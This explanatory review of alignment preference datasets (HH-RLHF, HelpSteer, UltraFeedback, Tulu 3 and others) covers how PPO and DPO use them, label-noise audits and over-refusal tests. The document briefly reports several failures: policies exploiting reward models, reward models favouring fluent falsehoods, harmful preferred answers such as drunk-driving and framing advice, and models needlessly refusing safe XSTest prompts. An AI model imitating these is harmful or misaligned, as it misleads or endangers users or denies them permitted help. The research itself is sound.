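# Do common alignment preference datasets improve model behaviour? Evidence on their quality and transfer

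## Preference datasets and how models are trained on them

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a person or an AI judge preferred. Developers use these datasets late in training a chat model, to turn a system that can only continue text into a helpful, honest and safe assistant. Much of the public research on this kind of training relies on a few open datasets. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, observed that researchers kept reusing them while knowing little about when or why one might be better than another.

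### From a preference pair to a trained model

A tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, gives a typical preference pair. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The *chosen* answer recommends acknowledging the delay politely and supplies a short draft with an apology and a new date. The *rejected* answer begins "Just say you were busy and didn't have time" and adds that professors have to deal with it. The chosen answer is more courteous, but it is also much longer and includes a template. Because the pair does not include the reason for the choice, training on it alone cannot teach a model which of these differences mattered.

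Preference training usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, the developer trains the model on prompts with good example answers, making those answers more probable token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The developer also uses the finished SFT model as a fixed reference to measure how far preference training has moved the model.

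To turn choices into something a computer can optimise, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the reward of answer A, a single number for how good it is, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A reward gap of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so people should prefer the better answer 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, because only the gap matters. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each answer's reward plus some random error and picks whichever looks higher. The formula therefore treats disagreement between people as random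 error around one shared scale, even where two groups consistently want different things.

A reward model is a language model adapted to output such a reward for any answer. For each pair, with $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, training minimises the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point lower, the loss is about 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times as strong. Training treats every label as correct, so when the model ranks a pair correctly but the label is wrong, the stronger correction pushes the model in the wrong direction. Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one.

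Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) compared the logistic curve with real choices in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve closely, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. So the scores can predict crowdworkers' choices well, but the comparison doesn't show whether those choices were good.

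The classic next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), most often with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes an answer to a prompt and the reward model scores it. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected score, and the update makes the answer more likely if its score was above the estimate and less likely if it was below. PPO limits how far one update can move the probability of any token. A separate penalty, with strength $\beta$, grows as the model drifts from the SFT reference.

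The answers are *on-policy*, meaning they come from the model being trained. PPO can therefore reach good answers that aren't in the dataset, but it can also find answers that the reward model overrates. Bai and colleagues measured this overrating by splitting their data in half, fitting a reward model to each half, training a chat model against one and grading it with the other. The two reward models' scores roughly agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training scored the chat model higher.

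Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the same goal as above, high reward with a penalty for drift, which has an exact solution: the ideal model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Read backwards, this expresses the reward of an answer through the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only reward gaps, so the extra term cancels, and the loss for one pair becomes

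$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

In this expression, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$. The frozen SFT reference is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ again sets how strongly the method resists drift. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the implied preference is 50%. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, an implied reward gap of 1 requires the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one to grow about 22,000-fold. For answers of several hundred tokens, that is a change of only a few per cent per token.

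The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. Each term sums logarithms over the answer's tokens, so long answers can produce larger terms than short ones. For this reason, the open training recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024) divides each term by the length of its answer.

PPO and DPO also use a dataset differently. In PPO, the pairs train the reward model, and the chat model learns from answers it generates itself. In standard DPO, the chat model trains directly on the recorded answers, which other models have usually written (*off-policy* data), so the quality of the answers matters as well as the quality of the labels.

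### The main open datasets

To make HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), Bai and colleagues had US crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models and choose between two answers at each turn. In the helpfulness task, workers picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* answer, which counts as the rejected one in the dataset. The chat continued from the worker's pick, so the model's behaviour got worse as these conversations went on. The team later concluded that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. About 20 people had produced some 80% of the data when Anthropic vetted the workers.

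Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) worried that models trained only on preferences would learn to favour long answers for their length. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer*, they therefore had annotators grade each answer separately instead of choosing between answers. One annotator graded each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected at least three sets of grades per answer, had annotators grade the two answers to a prompt one after the other, and discarded roughly half of all annotations in quality control. Developers can create preference pairs from either dataset by treating the higher-graded answer as chosen.

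Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human annotators. They took prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written rationale. The prompts include the questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so a model trained on the full dataset has already seen those questions when it is tested on TruthfulQA.

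The preference mixture in *Tulu 3* adapts this procedure, using newer models to write the answers and GPT-4o to score them. It also reuses 41,635 UltraFeedback entries with the TruthfulQA questions removed. The answer with the highest average score becomes the chosen answer, and a random lower-scoring one the rejected answer. One component of 19,444 pairs matches an answer from the Tulu SFT model with one from another model. Another component, of 19,890 pairs, uses no judge. Instead, GPT-4o relaxes one constraint in a prompt, and the answer to the altered prompt serves as the rejected answer to the original.

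AI labels are cheap, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models. Wang and colleagues said they paid people to label data partly because of this restriction and partly because GPT-4's biases as an annotator are unknown.

Two other datasets are by-products of public websites. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site of that name as a platform for ranking models. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Only the first two votes give a chosen answer. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains Reddit comments and no model output. Stanford researchers paired comments on the same post and marked one as preferred if it had the higher score despite appearing later, since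 earlier comments have more time to collect votes.

| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the answers | Who labelled them | Original purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | about 160,000 pairs | Anthropic models | US crowdworkers | training a helpful, harmless assistant | Bai and colleagues |
| SHP | 385,563 pairs | Reddit users | Reddit voters, indirectly | reward models and text evaluation | Stanford |
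| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts, 340,025 pairs | 17 models | GPT-4 | AI feedback for open models | Cui and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | 37,120 graded answers | one Nvidia model | about 200 US annotators | separating helpfulness from length and other traits | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts, two answers each | mostly Nvidia models | about 1,000 US annotators | reward models with few licence limits | Wang and colleagues |
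| Chatbot Arena | over 240,000 votes by early 2024 | many competing models | website visitors | ranking models | Chiang and colleagues |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 271,409 pairs (8B model), 334,302 (70B) | many models, including Tulu itself | mostly GPT-4o | DPO training of Tulu 3 | *Tulu 3* |

Nectar is one of the AI-labelled datasets. According to The Decoder's *Starling 7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, it has 183,000 prompts, each with seven answers from various models, giving 3.8 million comparisons, and its makers built it to train the Starling chat model. Hugging Face, which hosts it, lists its last update as March 2024.

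Several of these datasets are still used, though often for purposes other than preference training. *ORBIT* (2026) uses HelpSteer to test a method for steering a model's style without retraining it. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) turns HelpSteer2 into a benchmark of whether a model can adapt to different people's priorities. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena had gathered more than 3 million votes by April 2025, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses Arena votes to study how human standards rise over time. As early as 2024, Wang and colleagues wrote that two older datasets, HH-RLHF and the first HelpSteer, needed updating because models had outgrown them.

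### What leading laboratories disclose

HH-RLHF is the only dataset here that a leading laboratory collected while developing its own assistant. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) used ten questions to review the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found no other case of a company publishing the preference data behind its models. The early reports did describe how the data was collected, even though the data was not published. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it had hired about 40 contractors, and gave their demographics and instructions. In 2023, Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2.

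Later documents contain far less detail about preference data. Wang and colleagues noted that Meta reported 10 million samples for Llama 3, covering SFT and preference data together, without further detail. The 2025 reports on GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain whether or how human preference data are still used in training. Chalkidis links this lack of detail to commercial secrecy, a shift in attention to reasoning and new capabilities, and the spread of model-generated data.

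Outsiders therefore cannot check how closely the open datasets resemble those the laboratories use. Most published experiments use open data and open models of about 1 to 13 billion parameters, so their results apply most directly to developers who do the same.

### Three assumptions behind preference training

The case for training on these datasets assumes that the labels record real differences in quality, that the model learns those differences and not something correlated with them, and that what it learns carries over to behaviour people care about.

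Some preference labels are wrong, and researchers call these errors *label noise*. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Stanford warns that the preferred comment in SHP is not necessarily the more factual one, and that visible scores on Reddit attract further votes. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a reward model learns a habit that most annotators share as if it were a real preference.

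A reward model can learn the wrong thing even from correct labels. If better answers also tend to be longer, length becomes a *shortcut*, a surface feature that predicts the label without making the answer better. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that a single reward number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the effects of the annotator's culture and the interface they used. A reward model that relies on a shortcut can still be highly accurate on unseen pairs from the same dataset, because the same feature predicts those labels too.

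The last assumption concerns *transfer*, or whether an effect extends to behaviour, tasks or models the dataset did not cover. Developers often test a trained model by asking an LLM judge, a language model that compares or grades answers, which of two replies is better. That test closely resembles how AI-labelled datasets are made, so a gain on it is weak evidence about truthfulness or safety. Bai and colleagues found that their own reward models strongly preferred a fluent but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections to a reply that admitted not knowing. Anthropic researchers had written the inaccurate answer by hand, but the reward models had trained only on text from language models.

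## How many preference labels are wrong or arbitrary

Two annotators may mark different answers as better because one of them made a mistake, such as overlooking a false statement. They may also want different things, as when one likes a short reply and the other a detailed one. Or they may have no settled preference and pick an answer only because the task requires it. The recorded labels look the same in each case, but a developer can correct only the mistakes. A difference in taste has no correct label to restore, and a model can learn nothing useful from a label with no preference behind it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the causes of annotator disagreement, makes a related distinction between random and systematic variation, only the second of which a model can learn.

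### Three explanations for the same agreement rate

The usual first check on a dataset is its agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same verdict. Reported rates are often around 75%. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared the judgements of trained in-house annotators and members of the public on the same 209 items, and the two groups agreed on 70%. Three doctoral students who labelled 300 pairs for *TaP* (2025), a system for generating preference data automatically, agreed on almost 80%. A rate of 73% to 76% is therefore a realistic starting point.

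Suppose first that every pair has a correct answer and that each annotator independently picks the wrong one with probability $e$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

An error rate of $e = 0.16$ gives an agreement rate of $0.706 + 0.026 \approx 0.73$. An agreement rate of 76% corresponds to an error rate of about 14%. On this reading, roughly one label in six or seven is wrong.

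Annotators would also agree 73% of the time if nobody made mistakes but the two answers in 54% of pairs were so close in quality that each annotator in effect tossed a coin. They would agree on the other 46% of pairs and on half of the near-ties. With 48% near-ties, they would agree 76% of the time. Stable differences in taste can produce the same 73% figure. If 84% of people always prefer one style and 16% always prefer another, two people drawn at random will agree on 73% of the pairs that differ in style.

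An agreement rate of 73% between annotators could mean that 16% of labels are wrong, that more than half are arbitrary, or that every label accurately records what one person wanted. Collecting more labels per comparison helps only in the first case, where a majority vote among three annotators cuts the error rate from 16% to about 7%. If two responses are nearly tied, the result of the vote is still arbitrary. If annotators' tastes differ, the vote mostly removes the minority's preferences from the data.

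The calculation also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If they share a weakness, such as trusting any answer that cites sources, they will agree on wrong labels, which raises the agreement rate. This matters especially for AI judges. In *TaP*, the language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for the students, but models with similar training could also make similar mistakes.

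### Near-ties and changes of mind

Asking the same person twice is one way to separate these explanations, because someone with a stable preference should give the same answer again, while a random choice or careless slip will often come out differently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people return after three days to judge pairs they had already seen, without access to their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small (the margin of error is about ±11 points), but these people agreed with themselves no more often than different annotators usually agree with each other. They were choosing the answer they would personally like to receive, so there was no correct answer for them to miss. "Slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

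The comparison by Yan and colleagues also suggests that many disagreements between annotators involve near-ties. Their annotators could choose either answer as better or rate the two as equally good. The trained annotators and the public gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5% of items, about nine of the 209. On another 25.5%, one group saw a difference in quality and the other did not. When the researchers counted only verdicts that one answer was better, consistency rose to 77%, with 6.5% opposite. If a dataset forces annotators to choose, many of these near-ties are recorded in the same way as clear preferences.

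The same researchers tested GPT-4 on 85 items selected mainly because the two human groups had differed on them. GPT-4 matched the trained annotators on 64% of them and the public on 44%. The 64% isn't comparable with the 70% for people because GPT-4 received the harder items, but the paper presents the two figures together as if AI labels were less consistent with expert opinion.

### Disagreements about taste

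Most published datasets include only one final label per pair, so outsiders cannot see whether annotators disagreed. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind HelpSteer2, which had three to five annotators per pair, and MultiPref, which had four. They counted a pair as divergent if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The HelpSteer2 figures include pairs that Nvidia had removed from the published dataset because of high disagreement.

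The researchers then read samples of divergent pairs and recorded likely causes, allowing several per pair. The most common cause was the amount of detail, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, annotators disagreed about a 356-word and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Formatting contributed in 20% and 32% of cases, respectively, and an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed in 14% and 24%.

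On this evidence, most disagreement in the two datasets comes from taste or unclear prompts. However, the researchers inferred the causes from the text, and their agreement on them was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 means chance and 1 perfect agreement). If an annotator had no real preference and picked the longer answer by default, the researchers would interpret that choice as a preference for detail.

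Standard reward models do not preserve disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained several and found that they favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. A Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels from MultiPref gave its favoured answer an average probability of 79% when annotators agreed on a winner, and 66% when most annotators had called the pair a tie. A chat model trained against such rewards learns firm preferences that the annotators did not share.

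### Answers without a settled preference

People sometimes answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and researchers call these answers *non-attitudes*. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference datasets contain non-attitudes too. The paper distinguishes them from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and from measurement artefacts, such as a rating by someone who misread the task. Only the remaining responses reflect genuine preferences, and even these can be weakly formed.

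Testing whether annotators are consistent requires the same person to rate the same material more than once, which rarely happens in the main training datasets. The study therefore used PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. It compared each annotator's scores for very similar items and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. 20% of the comparisons in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

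In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, reply and model were identical across ratings. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unstable preference. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the 57% share of non-attitudes does not apply to all ratings. Giving the same score twice on a 100-point scale is also harder than choosing the same one of two answers twice.

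Ratings also varied with a prompt's wording. In PluriHarms, pairs of differently worded prompts with the same meaning received scores more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One person gave a score of 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that these inconsistencies did not cancel out as random errors would. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little of the difference, so a developer could not easily screen for it when hiring.

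Part of this link may come from the measure itself. A person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent and also has a high average harm rating. A flipped verdict does not show which of the two verdicts was right. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

The researchers also report that the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which counts against simple inattention as the explanation. They argue that better statistical models, with separate error rates for each annotator, would not solve the problem, because such models still treat every response as a noisy measurement of an underlying preference, and a person with a non-attitude has none. The case for such models is stronger for constructed preferences. If someone would choose answer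 A on 75% of occasions, the variation does contain information about a weak preference, and the researchers accept that training on it can be reasonable.

### Six sources of unreliable labels in HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF has one label per pair, so checking its labels requires an outside standard. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao et al., 2024) used a committee of eight highly rated reward models. All eight agreed with the human label on 37.1% of pairs, four to seven agreed with it on 37.2%, one to three on 18.7%, and none on 7.1%. All eight agreed with 22% of harmlessness labels, compared with 42% of helpfulness labels.

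Most of the committee therefore disagreed with more than a quarter of the labels, but those labels aren't necessarily wrong. Models of this type learned from datasets such as UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, so the committee's votes partly measure how far Anthropic's crowdworkers differed from GPT-4. The researchers then had three people relabel 40 pairs from each of the four agreement levels and explain their choices. Unlike the original crowdworkers, these annotators could mark both answers as good or both as bad.

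The researchers used the explanations to identify six sources of unreliable labels. They looked for these sources in three groups of pairs: those where the whole committee and most of the new annotators rejected the original label, those where most annotators called both answers bad, and those where the annotators could not agree.

| Source | Committee and annotators reject the label | Both answers bad | Annotators disagree |
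|---|---|---|---|
| Clear labelling mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good answer | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In a typical labelling mistake, the chosen answer suggests board games to a user who has already heard about them and wants other ideas for a date, while the rejected answer offers dancing, hiking and cooking. Differences in criteria often arose when one answer addressed the question directly and the other asked for more information. Differences in threshold arose when annotators saw the same weakness in an answer but disagreed about how much it mattered.

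Clear mistakes are concentrated in the 7.1% of pairs where the whole committee opposed the label. If the 64% applied to all of these pairs, clear mistakes in this group would make up about 4.5% of the dataset. That estimate is probably too high, because the 64% covers only cases that the new annotators also rejected. Other groups may also contain mistakes, and a sample of 40 pairs per group cannot establish the total.

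The pairs with two bad answers are a different problem. They were especially common in the harmlessness data, where both answers might explain how to cheat in an exam. Yeh and colleagues point out that a crowdworker who had to choose would have picked one arbitrarily or because of a minor detail.

### Google's audit of HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2

A larger audit came from Google in 2026. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for labels that conflict with the labels on similar records. For every pair in HH-RLHF, their method finds the 15 records with the most similar prompts. It then gives Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, the conversation and both answers, and measures the probability that the model assigns to the human choice. The method repeats this measurement 15 times, each time showing the model one of the similar records and its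 label first. The effect of record $j$ on record $i$ is

$$\Delta_{ij} = \log P(y_i \mid x_j, y_j, x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the conversation with its two answers and $y_i$ is the human choice. If seeing record $j$ cuts the probability of the human choice from 60% to 30%, the effect is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The method averages the 15 effects and measures how far the average lies from those of the neighbouring records, in standard deviations.

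Extreme scores in either direction are suspicious. A very low score means the model assigned the label an ordinary probability at first, but a low one once it was given examples of how people labelled similar cases. A very high score usually means the label's probability was low from the start and the examples raised it somewhat. A filter based only on the initial probability would have missed more than 99% of the low-scoring records later confirmed as faulty.

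The researchers flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most extreme scores out of 160,800. They then gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each flagged record, along with the similar record that had lowered its probability most. They told Gemini to report a problem only if a label was objectively wrong and to ignore toss-ups. It reported wrong labels in 32.4% of the flagged records, compared with 14.9% of 1,490 records chosen at random. Including the similar records, it reported 3,873 wrong labels.

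Some faulty labels are dangerous. In one example from the test data, a person who has been drinking asks whether they can drive. The chosen answer suggests trying it to find out, while the rejected one recommends a bus or an Uber. In other faulty labels, the chosen answer contains invented web links, asks needless clarifying questions or breaks off mid-sentence. In some cases, though, the crowdworker may have followed different rules from Gemini, the referee. Gemini was told to put harmlessness before helpfulness, whereas Anthropic had collected the two kinds of judgment in separate tasks.

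The 14.9% for random records depends heavily on the referee, so it is not a reliable estimate of HH-RLHF's error rate, even though it is close to the 16% in the earlier calculation. In a second random sample, of 350 records, Gemini marked 19.7% as faulty. When the researchers repeated some of its judgments on HH-RLHF with the same settings, only 91% of the verdicts stayed the same.

The verdicts of other models differed much more. The researchers also had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 check the labels of 448 pairings from the test data. Gemini marked the label as wrong in 38.4% of these pairings, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. All three gave the same verdict on only 48%. If their verdicts had been independent, with the same rates, the three would have agreed on about 33%.

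The error count therefore depends heavily on how many referees must agree. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the test data, at least two of the three referees confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. If the count for random training records fell in the same proportion, the error rate would drop from 14.9% to about 9% if two referees had to agree and 3% if all three did. These figures are only illustrative, because the audit used a single referee for the training data, but they show that no single error rate is very reliable. The audit better supports the claim that flagged records contain about twice as many faulty labels as random ones, because the same referee judged both.

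To test whether the faulty labels affected training, the researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on the full dataset. Afterwards, the model ranked the chosen answer higher in 71% of a sample of unflagged records, but in only 41% of the confirmed errors. Although it had trained on the faulty labels too, the rest of the data had in effect outweighed them.

This may be one reason repairing the data made so little difference. The researchers repaired it by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 2,890 records and deleting 974 records from pairings in which Gemini had found fault with both. Reward accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.45% to 68.96%, a gain of about 44 pairs out of 8,535. Another run on repaired data, with a different random seed and an earlier version of the training software, reached only 68.55%. In a better-controlled comparison, with five runs on each dataset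 from a shared starting point, accuracy on a corrected test set rose by 0.15 percentage points. The gain was clearer, at 3.6 points, on the 142 test pairs whose labels the researchers had reversed.

The repairs may also have been too few. If 14.9% of all labels were faulty by Gemini's standard, about 24,000 labels would need repair, but the researchers changed or removed fewer than 4,000. Errors in the test set also limit what reward accuracy can show, and may partly explain why reward models agree with the recorded label in only about 70% to 80% of pairs. Song and colleagues did not test whether the repaired data improved the model's written answers. Deliberately flipping labels is a more direct way to measure how much such errors matter.

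For HelpSteer2, which has grades instead of choices, the researchers reversed the test. Among 8,433 answers with the top grade for helpfulness, they flagged 344 that made other top-graded answers less probable when the model saw them as examples. They then searched for similar answers, graded 0 or 1, to similar prompts, which left 70 pairs. Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 18 of these (25.7%), compared with 4 of 70 (5.7%) in a comparison sample of unflagged answers.

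In one confirmed case, a student asked for literature on road-reporting systems. An answer with apparently invented references received a 4, while a similar answer with invented statistics received a 1. The researchers suspect that annotators reward fluent, well-formatted falsehoods, a mistake that agreement rates cannot detect when annotators share it. Neither percentage is an error rate for HelpSteer2, because the pairings were selected for having similar answers with very different grades.

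### The scoring error in UltraFeedback

Errors can also enter after the judge has rated the answers. Besides the four separate ratings, UltraFeedback contains a written critique of each answer by GPT-4, with an overall score. In 2023, Argilla, which makes data-annotation tools, sorted the answers by score and found that some of the highest-scoring ones were bad. Their critiques were highly negative, but their overall score was 10, the maximum. Argilla reported the problem to the dataset's creators and narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples.

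The error mattered because the developers of Zephyr, a popular open chat model, had used the overall score to select the chosen answers. When Argilla averaged the four separate ratings instead, the chosen answer changed in about half of all cases. The scoring error can explain only a small part of that change, since 2,000 examples are about 3% of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts. Most of it must come from using the average rating instead of the overall score, even though both came from the same AI judge. Each prompt has four answers, often of similar quality, so a small change in scoring can easily change which one ranks first.

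*Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness and safety conflict, reducing UltraFeedback's four ratings to a single preference label requires deciding which matters more. Different labels for the same comparison may then reflect different priorities rather than an error.

Argilla's version of the data replaced about half of the chosen answers, but this barely changed the scores of a model trained on it. Argilla trained the model, called Notus, with Zephyr's recipe and changed only the preference dataset. On AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers with those of a reference model, Notus won 91.4% of the time and Zephyr 90.6%. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Notus received 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34.

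## What the preferred answers contain

In a preference pair, "chosen" only means better than the alternative. If both answers help a student cheat in an exam, the less detailed one is correctly labelled "chosen". Fixing wrong labels would not remove such pairs, because their labels are right.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between rewards, so it treats two bad answers with rewards of −3 and −1 the same as two good ones with rewards of 1 and 3. This may do little damage to a reward model, which can learn that one bad answer beats a worse one and still score a good answer above both. PPO may then train the chat model to give answers like the good one. The risk is greater when a developer trains the chat model directly on the recorded answers. SFT makes all the chosen answers more probable, whatever their quality, and DPO moves the model away from the worse answer but not necessarily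 towards a good one.

### Harmful and failed answers in HH-RLHF

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the preferred answers in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which contains about 42,000 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers read 400 of the preferred conversations to draw up three categories, then labelled a random sample of 4,200 by hand. They assessed how good the preferred answers were in absolute terms, not whether the crowdworkers had picked the right ones.

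They found 11.8% acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. In one of these, a person calls old people a burden on society, and the model replies that this sounds unfair and offers to talk about it. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to answer. It wrote nonsense, repeated the question, said it didn't understand or asked for more information. One model, asked for a list of perverse words, produced the placeholder "<one of the words from the list>". The remaining 43.7% were harmful. If these shares hold for the whole harmlessness part, it contains only about 5,000 good responses to bad requests and more than 18,000 harmful answers marked as preferred.

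In one conversation, a detective with no leads asks whom to frame for a murder and suggests a homeless man who has no alibi. The model had already suggested what kind of person to frame. In the preferred answer, it asks whether the detective has other homeless friends to choose from. In the rejected answer, it proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. A crowdworker could reasonably call the rejected answer worse, but neither is a good example of how a model should behave. Such situations were common because each conversation continued from the more harmful answer. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that they could explore bad behaviour thoroughly.

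The exact percentages depend on judgement. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, most of them only once. When they labelled 400 a second time, the category totals barely changed, but agreement on individual conversations was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50). For example, one annotator accepted a reply that criticised the Black Lives Matter movement as too confrontational, while another labelled the reply harmful. The categories also fit some conversations poorly. Anthropic had not defined harm, and some workers asked harmless questions, such as what the model would write with alphabet soup. A friendly answer to that question is not a refusal, a failure or a harm. Asking for more information, which the audit counts as a failure, can also be a sensible response to an unclear request. The acceptable share could therefore be somewhat higher than 11.8%, but good answers would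 be the majority only under a very different reading of the conversations.

BeaverTails, a later safety dataset built partly from Anthropic's material, has the same problem as HH-RLHF. Its own annotators judged 45% of its preferred answers harmful. But each answer in BeaverTails is also labelled safe or unsafe, so developers can remove pairs in which the preferred answer is unsafe. HH-RLHF has no such labels, so someone first has to read the answers or train a classifier to find the unsafe ones. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a classifier, but it recognised only 52% of the acceptable answers.

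### What small models learned from the full dataset

The same researchers then tested what models learn from this data. They chose three older models without extensive safety training, GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, so that any refusals would come from HH-RLHF. Each model went through one round of SFT on the preferred answers and two rounds of DPO. One version of each model trained only on the helpfulness part (about 118,000 pairs), another on the full dataset (about 161,000 pairs), and a third on a filtered dataset that excluded any pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim", "American" or "older".

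The test was XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. The safe prompts, such as a question about terminating a contract, contain wording that might trigger a needless refusal. The models answered each prompt 25 times, and a program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I'm sorry".

| Model | Safe prompts refused: helpfulness only | Safe: full | Safe: filtered | Unsafe prompts refused: helpfulness only | Unsafe: full | Unsafe: filtered |
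|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
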